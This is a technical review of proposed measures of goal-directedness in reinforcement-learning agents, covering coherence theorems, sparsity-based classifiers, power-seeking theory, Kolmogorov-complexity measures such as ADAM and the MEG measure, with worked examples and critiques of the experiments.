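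Dimitrakakis argues that in a two-stage game whose first stage gives no reward, the agent should choose the policy with the greatest expected information gain, a measure of how much its observations will change its beliefs about the environment. He proves a bound on the agent's expected loss in the second stage under the worst possible payoff function. In longer games, the agent must also weigh what it could learn against the reward it could get in the current stage, and the theorem does not cover this trade-off.

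For those games, Dimitrakakis tested three agents on randomly generated MDPs. The greedy agent estimated the transition rules from its experience and chose the policy that looked best for the current stage. The second agent sampled a set of transition rules from its beliefs and acted as if they were true. The third acted on the most favourable plausible rules, so it tended to try things it knew little about. Against an opponent that exploited gaps in the agent's knowledge, the greedy agent's regret grew in proportion to the number of stages, while the two exploring agents' regret grew slowly.

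When the payoffs were random, exploring brought no advantage. The greedy agent had to visit different states to collect the changing payoffs, so it learned about the environment anyway. Dimitrakakis concludes that an agent does not need curiosity if constantly changing goals already force it to explore.

The random opponent spread its payoffs across all the states, while the hostile opponent concentrated its payoffs on a few, so the experiment can't separate the effect of hostility from the effect of sparsity. A random opponent that placed the whole payoff in one state at each stage would be a better comparison. The greedy agent might still do well against it, since the agent would have to travel to a new state each time.

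## Testing policies for the pursuit of distant rewards

In every example so far, the reward was known and the question was how an agent should behave. In a test for goal-directedness, an observer sees a policy without knowing what reward it serves and tries to find out whether the policy pursues a distant reward.

### A reward for every policy

Testing a policy for the pursuit of distant rewards is difficult because every policy is optimal for some reward. For any policy π, we can define a reward that is 1 when the agent takes the action π prescribes and 0 otherwise. Following π then gives a reward of 1 at every step, the maximum possible. Any departure from π lowers the immediate reward by 1 and doesn't increase later rewards, so π is the only optimal policy, whatever the discount factor.

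Suppose an agent in the ten-cell corridor paces between cells 3 and 4 forever. This pacing is optimal if the reward is for going right in cell 3 and left in cell 4. Similarly, lying still is optimal for a rock if the reward is for lying still.

An agent that considers only the next reward would also follow π perfectly under this scheme, so the observer can learn about foresight only by restricting which rewards are allowed.

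### Values with no immediate payoff

Wentworth (2024), in *Coherence of caches and agents*, allows no rewards along the way. Only the state at the end counts. In his example, a player holds a whole number from 0 to 99 and changes it once a turn for ten turns, scoring points only for the final number. From 23, the permitted operations lead to 23, 25, 22 or 70. The value of holding 23 on turn 5 must therefore equal the largest of the values of those four numbers on turn 6. In general,

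V(s, t) = max V(s′, t + 1)

where s′ ranges over the states that the agent can reach in one step. This is the Bellman equation without the immediate reward. It holds whatever the final numbers are worth, so an observer can find a mistake in a table of values by comparing a few entries, without knowing the player's goal.

An observer who has a policy but no table must check whether any values satisfy the equation and also make each of the policy's choices a best choice. Wentworth considers two rules for ties. Under the strict rule, an agent must choose at random between equally good options, so an agent that never randomises reveals a strict preference with every choice. Under the lenient rule, the agent may pick any of the best options, but the values can't all be equal.

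His smallest example has two states, A and B. In each, the agent could stay but moves to the other. Moving from A to B implies that B is worth more than A, and moving back implies the opposite, so no values satisfy the strict rule. Under the lenient rule, A and B must have the same value, so the policy fails if there are no other states.

The strict rule also excludes sensible policies. Without discounting, an agent with time to spare can step left from cell 5 of the corridor and still reach the prize, so both actions have the same value. Under the strict rule, the agent would have to choose between them at random, so the policy "go right" would fail, although it passes under the lenient rule.

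### The toy coherence theorem

Wentworth and David Lorell turned the lenient rule into a theorem in *A simple toy coherence theorem* (2024). The theorem applies to deterministic MDPs in which the agent observes the whole state and receives no reward before a final time T. Every policy is optimal if all final states are worth the same, so the theorem includes a non-triviality condition. It states that the policies optimal only in that trivial case are exactly those whose choices contradict each other along a chain linking all the final states.

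The proof begins with two states from which the agent can reach either A or B on the next step. Suppose the policy chooses A from one and B from the other. If both choices are optimal, A and B must have the same value, since each must be worth at least as much as the other. The value of A is the value of the final state the policy reaches from A, and likewise for B, so those two final states must also have the same value. If such equalities link all the final states, they must all have the same value. If not, one can group the final states that must be equal, rank the groups in line with the policy's choices, and use each group's rank as its value.

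Suppose an agent can move from any room of a house to any other in one step but always stays where it is. Each room must then be at least as valuable as every other, so all rooms have the same value and the policy fails the test.

The test must ban earlier rewards, because otherwise one could reward the agent for whatever it does. Even with the ban, passing is a weak requirement. A policy that circles endlessly through nine of a house's ten rooms passes, because it is optimal if those nine are worth 1 and the tenth is worth 0.

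The test result also depends on what counts as a state. Suppose a building has a front door and a side door, and both lead to rooms A and B. A visitor who chooses A after entering by the front door and B after entering by the side door has contradictory preferences. But if the state includes the door the visitor used, there are four final states instead of two, and the contradiction disappears. In the extreme case, the agent always starts in the same place and only one route leads to each final state. Every policy then passes the test, because each route is the best way to reach its final state.

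*A simple toy coherence theorem* extends the result to policies that are nearly optimal. For these policies, a contradiction implies that two values are close rather than equal. The proof does not cover agents that see only part of the state.

### A prize that can be collected again

A policy can fail this test even though it pursues a distant reward. Suppose a delivery round has ten stops in a circle, and at each stop the agent can drive to the next one or wait. It gets a reward of 1 each time it drives from stop 10 back to stop 1, and 0 otherwise. Only one of the 20 transitions is rewarded, so the reward density is 0.05.

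With a discount factor of 0.9, the optimal policy is always to drive on. At stop 1 this policy is worth about 0.59, all of it from payments at least ten moves away. But the policy still fails the test. Moving from stop 1 to stop 2 implies that stop 2 has at least as high a final value as stop 1, and the same holds for every other move, including the one from stop 10 back to stop 1. All ten stops must therefore have the same final value. The policy would fail even if someone had spent weeks searching for the shortest circuit of a real city. The two-state policy of switching between A and B also fails, although it is optimal if only the move from A to B pays.

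Wentworth acknowledges that a policy that fails the test may still maximise a discounted sum of rewards. He finds this uninteresting because such a sum can fit any behaviour. That is true if every transition can have its own reward, but the delivery round needs only one reward. The test identifies agents that care only about a single final moment, but other agents can also look far ahead.

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who worked with Xu on this problem, suggested a refinement. The observer draws a boundary around a part of the MDP where no transition pays, so that only actions that leave it can earn a reward. Equivalently, the agent receives a reward only in certain terminal states. The observer then asks three questions about the policy:

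1. When it goes to a terminal state, does it take the shortest path?
2. For each pair of terminal states, is there a number k such that it always goes to one of them unless the other is at least k steps nearer?
3. Do these comparisons put all the terminal states in one consistent order?

The second question fits an agent that discounts future rewards. Suppose one exit is worth 1, another is worth 0.7, and γ is 0.9. The agent should prefer the better exit until the other is at least four steps nearer, since 0.9³ is about 0.73 and 0.9⁴ is about 0.66. It may therefore consistently use different exits from different starting points. An observer can also use the questions to give a graded score by counting how many comparisons fail.

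The delivery policy passes if the boundary runs between stops 10 and 1, where the payment is, because the agent takes the shortest path there from every stop. But it would also pass with the boundary between any other two neighbouring stops, so the test can't locate the payment. Each additional paying transition lets more policies pass, until every transition can pay and every policy passes. The smallest number of paying transitions a policy needs to pass is therefore informative, which is why Xu and Rivera's measure includes sparsity.

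### Three ways to sample a policy

Xu, Ngo and Soto (2024), in *Measuring Coherence of Policies in Toy Environments*, replace the yes-or-no test with a probability. They call their measure coherence, and Xu and Rivera call the later version goal-directedness. Both use three ways of drawing a policy at random:

- Uniform policy sampling (UPS) picks a random action for each state.
- Uniform reward sampling (URS) draws a reward between −1 and 1 for every transition, which gives a random reward table, and then picks a policy that is optimal for it.
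- Uniform sparsity sampling (USS) draws rewards for only k of the transitions, sets the others to zero, and then picks an optimal policy.

The score of a policy π is a ratio of probabilities, such as

G(π) = P(π | URS) / P(π | UPS)

A score of 3 means an agent optimising a random reward is three times as likely to have this policy as an agent choosing its actions at random. Replacing URS with USS in the numerator gives a score for sparse rewards. Comparing USS with URS is meant to isolate the effect of sparsity, since both kinds of policy are optimal for some reward. Xu and Rivera also allow for nearly optimal policies, because no real system is perfect.

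It is impractical to calculate these probabilities directly. With ten states and four actions there are 4¹⁰ policies, or 1,048,576, and a tiny change in the rewards can change which one is optimal. The researchers therefore turn the question round. They toss a coin to decide between URS and UPS, draw a policy, and train a classifier to guess which method produced it. Let p be the probability of URS given the policy. By Bayes' rule,

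p = ½P(π | URS) / [½P(π | URS) + ½P(π | UPS)]

The probability of UPS, 1 − p, has the same denominator. Dividing one by the other gives

p / (1 − p) = P(π | URS) / P(π | UPS) = G(π)

so a classifier that outputs 0.75 assigns a score of 3. The result is only as accurate as the classifier's probabilities. If the classifier sees only a summary of the policy, every policy with the same summary gets the same score.

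The two-state world with A and B has four policies and is small enough to analyze without a classifier. Suppose γ is close to 1, so that only the average reward per step matters, and that USS assigns a reward to exactly one of the four transitions.

| Policy | UPS | URS | USS, one reward | USS ÷ URS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settle in A | 1/4 | 17/48 | 1/4 | 0.71 |
| Settle in B | 1/4 | 17/48 | 1/4 | 0.71 |
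| Keep switching | 1/4 | 7/24 | 3/8 | 1.29 |
| Never move | 1/4 | almost 0 | 1/8 | very large |

Under URS, settling in a state earns the same randomly drawn reward at every step, while switching between states earns the average of two draws. An average of two draws is less likely to be extreme than a single draw, so switching is the best policy slightly less often. Never moving is optimal only if staying in A and staying in B are almost equally good.

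Under USS, a positive reward for staying in A or B makes the agent settle there, and a positive reward for moving in either direction between them makes it keep switching. A penalty rules out one action and leaves two policies tied. Switching is the policy most typical of a sparse reward, although it fails Wentworth's test. The ratio of USS to URS is highest for never moving, which doesn't look much like the pursuit of a distant goal. That policy's score comes entirely from penalties. If all rewards were positive, its probability under USS would be zero and the probability of switching would be 1/2.

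Penalties cause the same problem in larger worlds. Xu, Ngo and Soto expect most policies to score zero often when only one transition has a reward, because hardly any policy is optimal for such a sparse reward when the agent can get from any state to any other. This is right only for a positive reward, and half the rewards in their procedure are negative. When the only reward is a penalty, every policy that never takes the penalized action is optimal. If USS chooses evenly among tied policies, each policy is at least half as likely under USS with one reward as under UPS, so none can score below 0.5.

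### POWER

A classifier needs features to work with, and the researchers took theirs from the theory of power-seeking in Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. This theory defines a state's power as the agent's average ability to achieve goals from there:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V⋆(s) − R(s)]

The average is taken over many reward functions R, which here assign rewards to states. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent has no control over where it starts, and the factor in front converts the discounted total into an amount per step.

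Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. In a dead end, the agent can only stay where it is, so its power is the average of one draw, 1/2. If it can either stay or move to a neighbouring state and remain there, its power is the average of the larger of two draws, 2/3. If it can visit the neighbour but must return on the next step, its power is (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ), or about 0.59 for γ = 0.9, because it can collect the neighbour's reward only on every other step.

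Turner and colleagues prove that in MDPs with certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open. In one small example, avoiding the dead end is optimal for at least half of the ways to shuffle a given set of rewards among the states. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) raises this to at least three quarters. The agent can stay forever in any of four states, one of which is the dead end. When the agent maximises its average reward, the dead end is optimal only if it has the highest reward of the four, which happens in at most a quarter of the shuffles.

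The tendency depends on foresight. With γ = 0 and independent random rewards, two neighbouring states are equally likely to have the higher next reward, so there is no tendency towards either, however many further options each one leads to.

Attaching rewards to states instead of transitions also changes which policies can be optimal. Turner and colleagues point out that if the agent can stay in either of two states, no state-based reward makes switching between them uniquely optimal, since staying in the better one is at least as good. In the two-state world, the score for switching would drop from 7/24 to zero under URS, so the same policy can score above or below average depending on whether rewards attach to transitions or states.

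### The experiment with ten states

Xu, Ngo and Soto generated 10,000 deterministic MDPs with ten states, four actions and a discount factor of 0.9. In every state, at least one action left the agent where it was. They solved half the MDPs for a reward drawn by USS and assigned random policies to the other half. They then trained a logistic regression and a small neural network to tell the optimal policies from the random ones without seeing the rewards.

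They tried three sets of features. The first was the raw policy with the transition rules and the discount factor. The second recorded how many steps the policy takes to enter a loop from each state and how long that loop is. The third, taken from the work on POWER, recorded how many states the agent could reach in one step from the states it visits and whether the policy stays put in each state.

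Staying put was the most informative feature, followed by the number of reachable states and then the distance to a loop. Optimal policies stayed put less often and visited states with more exits. Combining features added only 1 to 4 percentage points of accuracy, and the neural network was not much better than the logistic regression.

The result makes sense. A random policy stays put in at least 2.5 of the ten states on average, so it tends to have several separate resting places. An agent that looks ahead will usually leave a mediocre resting place for a better one. The classifier could therefore distinguish policies that are optimal for some reward function from random ones, which is useful. But testing the claim that sparse rewards favour far-sighted policies requires comparing sparse rewards with dense ones, not optimal policies with random ones.

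Xu and Rivera report that their classifiers' features and designs were not good enough to tell USS from URS in these worlds. This is weak evidence against the claim, because USS was hardly sparse in this experiment. The number of transitions with a reward was drawn uniformly from 1 to 40, so on average about half of them had one. Only one draw in ten gave rewards to four transitions or fewer. When half the transitions have a reward, more than two thirds of the states offer a positive reward on the next step. Xu, Ngo and Soto noted that the two methods gave almost equal results, and that detecting finer effects of sparsity would probably require a more complicated environment or a better classifier. An obvious next test would keep the ten states, fix k at 1 or 2, use only positive rewards, and compare the policies with those from URS.

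### What 10,000 draws can show

Xu and Rivera also looked at less structured MDPs, in which each action leads to every state with some random probability. They drew 10,000 reward functions and solved for the optimal policy for each one. The most common policy appeared between one and three times, so the distribution of optimal policies looked roughly uniform, and sparser rewards did not make it less uniform. They found a similar but slightly weaker pattern in deterministic MDPs with random transitions.

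One plausible explanation is that actions in such a world have similar long-term consequences. If every action can lead to many different states, the values of those states average out, and the immediate reward determines which action is best. If that reward is random, each action is best equally often.

However, the count of the most common policy is a very crude measure. If these MDPs also had ten states and four actions, there would be 1,048,576 possible policies. If all of them were equally likely, 10,000 draws would contain about 48 matching pairs, and the most common policy would usually appear twice. If only a tenth of the policies could ever be optimal, the most common policy would typically appear three times, which is still within the reported range. A single policy would have to be about 400 times as likely as under a uniform distribution to be expected four times in the sample.

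So sparsity could have concentrated the optimal policies tenfold without the researchers noticing. Counting the matching pairs would have revealed this, since there would be about 480 instead of 48. (With a million equally likely policies, the most common one would almost certainly appear more than once, so some of the runs may have used larger MDPs.) The result rules out the possibility that a handful of policies dominate, but it can't show that sparsity makes no difference.

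### Do short-sighted policies score low?

Xu and Rivera offer a loose argument that short-sighted policies will have low scores. Suppose a short-sighted policy takes the action a with the highest next reward in state s. If the policy is optimal, they reason, that reward must be very high, so many other policies that take a in s will be optimal too. The probability is spread over all of them, so each gets only a small share.

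The argument doesn't work for dense random rewards. A very high reward for action a determines the best choice in state s, but the agent still has to choose correctly in the other nine states. When every transition has its own random reward, exact ties almost never occur, so there is almost always only one optimal policy. The number of policies that take action a in state s is 4⁹, or 262,144, which is the same as the number that make any given far-sighted choice there.

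The argument is more plausible for sparse rewards, where ties are common. With ten states, four actions and a single penalty, three quarters of all policies are optimal, and each optimal policy is only slightly more likely than under UPS. But there are so many ties because the reward specifies so little. A single distant positive reward can also leave ties between equally short routes.

When γ = 0, each of the four actions in a state is equally likely to have the highest reward, independently of the other states. URS, like UPS, then produces every policy with the same probability, so every score is 1. The same holds under USS if ties are broken at random. Any score other than 1 in the ten-state experiment must therefore come from rewards beyond the next step.

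This supports a weaker version of Xu and Rivera's conclusion. Their score depends on long-term consequences, but it measures them by the sampled rewards, using a discount factor the observer chooses. The agent's own reward may require no foresight, like the shaped rewards in the corridor. In the two-state world, an agent that receives an immediate reward of 1 for each move to A and each step spent there would settle in A and get an above-average score without looking ahead.

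### The Taxi experiment

To try the method in a larger environment, Xu and Rivera used Taxi, a standard task in which a taxi on a small grid picks up a passenger and delivers them to a destination. Taxi has 500 states and six actions, too many to sample exactly from the possible policies, so they approximated this by training policies with Q-learning for 10,000 episodes each. Fifty policies learned from rewards in every state, and another fifty from rewards in 1% of the states, or about five, with almost no reward in the rest. This tests sparsity much more strictly than the experiment with ten states.

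Neural network classifiers learned to tell the two groups apart, with a loss below 0.2 on policies held out from training, compared with about 0.69 for random guessing. But a classifier that separates two sets of fifty policies may be using any difference between them, including how far their training had progressed, since a rare reward spreads slowly through a Q-table. Xu and Rivera tried to prevent this by producing half the policies in each group with a planning method, Monte Carlo tree search. They then tested the classifiers on other kinds of policies.

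The first test used ordinary Taxi policies, trained with the game's usual reward of 20 for delivering the passenger, −10 for an illegal pickup or drop-off attempt, and −1 for every other step. The classifiers placed these policies firmly with the dense group at every training length beyond about ten episodes, even though the one large reward at the end might suggest the sparse group.

The second kind of policy came from Monte Carlo tree search, a form of decision-time planning. The classifiers rated these policies about the same as the ordinary Taxi policies, but with less confidence. There was no strong reason to expect a difference, since the score depends only on the policy.

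Scrambled policies gave the most damaging result. Xu and Rivera changed 70 to 80 actions in each Taxi policy so that the taxi got stuck in loops. This should have made the policies less goal-directed, but the ratings stayed roughly the same. They then swapped the actions in pairs in every state, which in Taxi's numbering exchanges south with north, east with west, and picking up with dropping off. The ratings still did not change, even though the taxi now drives the wrong way everywhere.

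The swap does preserve the set of states where the policy stays put. Xu and Rivera conclude that the classifiers were probably measuring how often a policy stays where it is. They suggest that Taxi rewards a delivery only once, while a policy trained on random state rewards can return to a good state and collect its reward repeatedly. If so, the classifiers distinguished repeatable rewards from one-time ones, and sparsity itself had little to do with the ratings.

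An earlier write-up of the experiment was much more favourable. It reported that the classifiers' predictions matched the researchers' intuitions, with lower ratings for scrambled policies, and that Taxi policies trained for less than about 10,000 episodes looked more like the sparse group than the dense one. But it used a different sparse group, made up of policies trained with rewards only in terminal states, which an agent can collect just once per episode, as in Taxi. The reversal between the two accounts therefore fits Xu and Rivera's explanation. Their paper calls the Taxi tests inconclusive, which is fairer because a measure of goal-directedness should detect when a taxi drives the wrong way.

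Xu and Rivera also tried Wentworth's condition directly. While a Taxi agent was learning, they tracked the average size of

Q(s, a) − γ max Q(s′, a′)

which should be zero if the values satisfy the Bellman equation without an immediate payoff. It grew with training. They took this as a sign that the condition is too strong, but the reward function alone explains the growth. Once the Q-values are accurate, the expression equals the immediate reward, which is −1 for most moves and −10 for most attempts to pick up or drop off. If the Q-table starts at zero, the average size must rise from zero to about 4, whether or not the agent is pursuing a distant delivery.

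### The language model experiment

Xu and Rivera also looked for an effect of sparsity in Llama-2-7B, Meta's seven-billion-parameter language model. They trained copies of the model further on solutions to school mathematics problems. One version used a dense loss, which scores the model's prediction of every token (a word or part of a word) in a solution. The sparse versions used a loss that scored only one or ten randomly chosen tokens per solution. Xu and Rivera then tested whether a classifier could identify which loss a model was trained with from its internal activations.

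The classifier learned from models trained on one set of problems and was tested on models trained on another. As expected, it rated the one-token models the most sparse, the ten-token models next and the dense models the least sparse. Its accuracy for the dense models exceeded 70%. The training therefore produced some detectable difference that carried over between datasets.

The trace probably has nothing to do with sparse rewards. If a solution has 100 tokens and each is equally likely to be the one scored, the expected one-token loss equals the dense loss. Both versions therefore push the model towards the same behaviour, but the one-token updates are noisier. As with the slot machine, this is noise around a fixed average, whereas a sparse reward in an MDP can favour different behaviour from a dense one.

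The loss also differs from a reward because it identifies the correct token, while a reward only indicates how good the model's own choice was. The model's predictions have no later consequences during this training, because it always reads the correct preceding text, regardless of what it predicted. It therefore has no distant payoff to pursue, and neither version gives it a reason to look ahead.

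(The paper is inconsistent about which tokens count. It mostly describes a random selection, but in one place it refers to the last tokens of the text. A loss on the end of a solution would be somewhat more like a reward for the final answer, but the model's earlier predictions would still not affect it.)

The classifier may have detected how much the models had learned, or how noisy their updates were. One way to check is to train a model with the dense loss on far fewer solutions, so that it receives as many scored tokens as the one-token model. If the classifier also labelled that model sparse, it would be responding to the amount of training.

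Xu and Rivera also applied the one-token classifier to a model trained with direct preference optimisation, which teaches a model to favour the better of two complete answers. The classifier labelled it sparse with an accuracy of about 66%, a result they describe as preliminary. Direct preference optimisation is more like a sparse reward, because one comparison covers a whole answer. But it also gives the model fewer signals per answer than the dense loss, so a classifier that responded only to the quantity of feedback could have produced the same label.

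## Measures of agency based on simple goals and prediction

Because every policy is optimal for some reward, a measure of goal-directedness has to limit the rewards it considers. Xu and Rivera limit how many transitions can give reward. Other researchers give more weight to goals with short descriptions, or ask how well a goal predicts a system's behaviour. Sparse rewards often have short descriptions, but so do some dense ones.

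### Sparse rewards and simple rewards

Suppose an MDP has 1,000 transitions and each reward is an 8-bit number. A full table of random rewards takes 8,000 bits. If only ten transitions, chosen at random, have rewards, a list of them takes 158 bits. Specifying their positions takes 78 bits, because there are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to choose ten transitions, and their values take another 80.

A dense reward can also have a short description if it follows a rule. The rule "minus the distance to state g" gives a nonzero reward on almost every transition. Describing it takes about 10 bits to name g, plus a short program that calculates distances in any MDP. If the program takes fewer than 148 bits, this dense reward is simpler than the ten random ones.

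The program's length depends on the programming language but not on how many transitions have nonzero reward. A list of random rewards gets longer with every entry. Fifty random rewards take 682 bits, even though 95% of the transitions have zero reward. In an MDP with a million transitions, listing random rewards for 1% of them would take about 161,000 bits, while the distance rule would need the same program plus 20 bits to specify g.

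Specifying a single reward of 1 for reaching g also takes about 10 bits, plus a very short program. In a deterministic MDP with discounting, this reward favours the same shortest route as the distance rule, but it requires much more lookahead, like the unshaped reward in the corridor. Two rewards can therefore be almost equally simple but differ greatly in the lookahead they require.

The standard measure of simplicity is Kolmogorov complexity, written K(x), which is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x. A random table rarely has a description much shorter than itself. At most about one table in a million has one that is 20 bits shorter. Switching to another programming language changes K(x) by no more than the length of a program that translates between the two languages. No program can calculate K(x) for every x.

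Xu and Rivera note that one could draw rewards from a distribution that favours simple rewards rather than sparse ones. Counting the rewarded transitions is much easier than finding the shortest description of a reward, but by that count the distance rule is as complicated as a random table.

### Agents and devices

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turns Dennett's intentional stance into a calculation. An observer can describe a system as a device, which maps inputs to outputs, or as an agent, which acts to achieve a goal. A falling stone is better described as a device, because "it wants to reach the ground" does not explain why its path is a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case, since "start heating if it is too cold" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple.

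The observer compares the two kinds of description as follows:

1. For each device on a list, the observer calculates the probability that it would have produced the system's actions. The observer multiplies this by a weight for the device and adds up the results. The sum is M_d.
2. For each goal on another list, the observer works out the best action at every step. The observer assumes that an agent takes a best action with probability 1 − ε and some other action with probability ε, and averages over all values of ε from 0 to 1. The weighted sum over goals is M_g.
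3. If both kinds of description were equally likely at the start, the probability that the system is an agent is M_g / (M_g + M_d).

Orseau and colleagues tested this in a small grid world with four coloured balloons. They moved a triangle around the grid and calculated how well each kind of description predicted its path. Each possible goal was to reach one of the balloons, with a reward of 1 there and 0 elsewhere, so all the rewards were sparse. A device chose its next move from its previous move and the kind of cell in front of it. The table gives each description's loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to the path, so a lower loss means a better prediction.

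| Path | Cost as a device | Cost as an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Heads for one balloon, then switches to another | 64.5 | 30.3 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

The difference of about 6.85 for the path to the magenta balloon means the agent description is roughly 940 times as likely as the device description. The agent description is also more likely for the slow route to the blue balloon, because a device that reacts only to nearby cells would be unlikely to get there. For the path that changes direction, the observer has to allow for agents that switch goals. Otherwise, the agent description scores 92.1, where lower is better, and the device description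 is more likely.

Neither description helps predict random movement. Assigning each of the 100 moves a probability of one in four would give a total log loss of 138.6 nats, lower than either description gives. The observer still reports a 92% probability that the system is a device, because those two descriptions are its only options.

The observer does some planning, since finding the best action for each goal means solving an MDP, but the system being observed may not plan at all. Orseau and colleagues give the example of the policy network in AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. The network plays well even without the program's tree search. Describing it as wanting to win at Go is much shorter than describing it mechanically, which would take a huge list of numbers.

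### How the comparison treats different rewards

Suppose the MDP with 1,000 transitions has 250 states and four actions, and the observer sees what the system does in every state. A table of its actions takes two bits per state, or 500 bits in total. Each additional bit in a description halves the description's weight.

If the policy is optimal for ten randomly placed rewards, the observer can describe it by listing those rewards, which takes 158 bits. This agent description is up to 342 bits shorter than the table of actions. The difference is smaller if several actions are equally good in many states, because the rewards do not determine which of them the agent takes. The distance rule gives an even shorter description if the program that calculates distances is short.

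One random dense table takes 8,000 bits, far more than the 500 bits for the policy. But many tables have the same optimal policy, and the observer adds up their weights. There are 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ possible tables and 2⁵⁰⁰ policies, so the tables for an average policy have a total weight of about 2⁻⁵⁰⁰, the same as the policy's table of actions. The comparison is therefore roughly even, leaving the ratio of URS to UPS, which is Xu and Rivera's score for dense rewards. They describe their method as related to this one, with uniformly random policies as a rough substitute for devices.

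However, instead of a table of actions, a device can be a program that contains a goal and a general planning algorithm. If the algorithm takes c bits, this device is only c bits longer than the goal. The agent description can therefore never be more than about 2ᶜ times as likely as the device description, however long the observer watches.

Orseau and colleagues suggest giving less weight to devices that take a long time to compute. A device that plans would then get less weight, while an agent would not be penalised for the time it spends planning. They recognise that almost everything might then look like an agent, so they propose doubling the penalty for the length of the goal. This may restore the balance between agents and devices, but they do not derive the factor of two from anything more basic.

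### Kosoy's measure

Kosoy (2023), in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, compares the complexity of a goal with the complexity of any policy that achieves it equally well. The measure has the name ADAM, for "Algorithmic Descriptive Agency Measure". The score of a policy π is

g(π) = the largest value, over all U and M, of [min K(π′) − K(U, M)]

Here U is a goal and M is a universal computer, which determines what the agent expects of the world before it has seen anything. The minimum runs over all policies π′ that achieve U at least as well as π does, on average, given those expectations. A high score means that the goal is easy to state but that no short program does as well at it as π. (Strictly, the formula takes a supremum, the limit that the values approach, because there may be no largest one.)

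If a goal is invented to fit the policy, the subtraction leaves roughly zero, because the reward for "doing whatever π does" takes about as many bits to describe as π itself. A rock also scores close to zero, because no policy can score much more than its own complexity, and the rock's policy of doing nothing is a very short program. Kosoy interprets the score as the number of bits in a policy's description that contribute to its agency.

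Kosoy also defines a simpler version in which the agent's expectations are fixed. This version is easy to adapt to the MDP with 250 states if every program can consult the transition rules. For a policy that is optimal for ten random rewards, describing the goal takes 158 bits and describing an equally good policy takes at most about 500, so the difference is at most about 342. For the distance rule, the difference is at most 490 minus the length of the distance program. For a random dense table, it is about 500 − 8,000, or −7,500. Some trivial goal will give a larger difference, so the policy's score is close to zero.

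The measure handles rare penalties better than a count of rewards does. Suppose the only nonzero reward is a penalty on one transition, which takes 10 bits to name. The rule "always take action 2" avoids the penalty unless it is on an action 2, and then "always take action 3" avoids it. Such rules take only a few bits, so the penalty does not help to explain a policy. Under USS, by contrast, a single penalty gives every policy that avoids it a share of the probability.

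Explicit planners are a more serious problem. In a finite MDP with known rules, a short program can read the description of a goal, try every policy and keep the best. If this program is c bits long, an optimal policy is at most c bits more complex than its goal, so no policy can score above c. A system that explicitly plans to reach g may therefore score low because planning algorithms are short. The figure of 342 bits applies only if the search program is excluded.

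The full version of the measure avoids this limit by using expectations that cover every computable world. The optimal policy for such expectations is that of AIXI, a theoretical agent that no computer can run, and its score is infinite. Kosoy acknowledges that the measure shares AIXI's other problems and plans to replace K with a measure of complexity suited to agents with limited computing power. This should also help in the finite MDP, because an exhaustive search would no longer count as a simple way to produce a good policy.

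Kosoy considers two variants that replace the shortest equally good policy with the probability that a policy generated by a random program does as well as π. If that probability is one in 1,024, the goal contributes 10 bits, before subtracting the goal's complexity. Whether the variants always agree with the original up to a constant is an open question.

The scores of random policies are also unclear. Xu and Rivera write that these policies score near zero, but Kosoy only conjectures that their average score is near zero. A related conjecture was that any two computable goals with the same AIXI policy must be equivalent in a certain local sense. This would have helped observers recover an agent's goal from its behaviour, but Kosoy later added a note that the conjecture is false as stated, though other versions might be true.

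### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) measure how much assuming that a system pursues a particular goal helps to predict its behaviour. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), requires a model of how an agent with that goal would behave. Since the agent may not be competent, they consider different levels of success. For each level, they use the most random policy that achieves it, which avoids assuming anything beyond the goal and the level of success.

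In an MDP, these policies have the form

π_β(s, a) = exp(βQ_β(s, a)) / the sum of exp(βQ_β(s, a′)) over all actions a′

where π_β(s, a) is the probability of taking action a in state s. The number β sets how strongly the agent favours better actions. At β = 0 it acts at random, and as β grows it approaches an optimal policy. Q_β is a version of the Q-function that assumes the agent will make its later choices in the same imperfect way.

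The score of a policy π for the goal U is then

MEG(π) = the largest value, over all β, of E[the sum over steps of ln π_β(s, a) − ln(1/A)]

where A is the number of actions and E stands for the average over the states and actions that π produces. The second term is the prediction of someone who guesses at random. The score is therefore the improvement over guessing.

Their simplest example is a mouse between two squares, one of which contains cheese. The mouse sees where the cheese is and goes towards it 80% of the time. The goal assigns 1 to getting the cheese and −1 to missing it. The model predicts best when it gives the mouse an 80% chance of going towards the cheese, which requires β = ln 2. The average log-probability of its predictions is then 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2, or −0.50, compared with −0.69 for random guessing. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always gets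 the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two actions.

To find β in a larger problem, MacDermott and colleagues start with any value and compare how much utility the model and the real policy earn. If the real policy earns more, they increase β, and otherwise they reduce it. The accuracy of the prediction has a single peak as β varies, so this procedure finds the best value. Fitting β also makes the units of the goal irrelevant, because doubling every reward halves the best β and leaves the score unchanged.

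A policy can't score above zero for a goal it can't affect, such as a reward that depends only on a coin toss. However, a policy that consistently acts against a goal can score highly for it. A mouse that avoids the cheese 80% of the time also scores 0.19, with a negative β. The researchers suggest that such scores could carry a minus sign.

If a policy is the only optimal one for a goal, it gets the maximum MEG score for that goal, which is T × ln A over T steps with A possible actions. This holds whether the goal is a sparse reward, a distance rule or a random table, because MEG has no penalty for complex goals. When the goal is unknown, the observer takes the highest score over a class of goals. The class has to be restricted, since any deterministic policy gets the maximum score for a goal defined by that policy's own actions. MacDermott and colleagues usually restrict it to goals defined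 by states.

### The CliffWorld experiments

MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG in CliffWorld, a grid of four rows and ten columns. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right, but the rest of the top row is a cliff. Wind blows the agent one extra square up with a probability of 0.3. The goal gives a reward of 10, each cliff square −10 and every other square −1.

They first added random moves to an optimal policy. The parameter ε sets how often the policy departs from its best action. For each policy, they calculated the score for the true reward and then trained a neural network to search for the state-based goal with the highest score.

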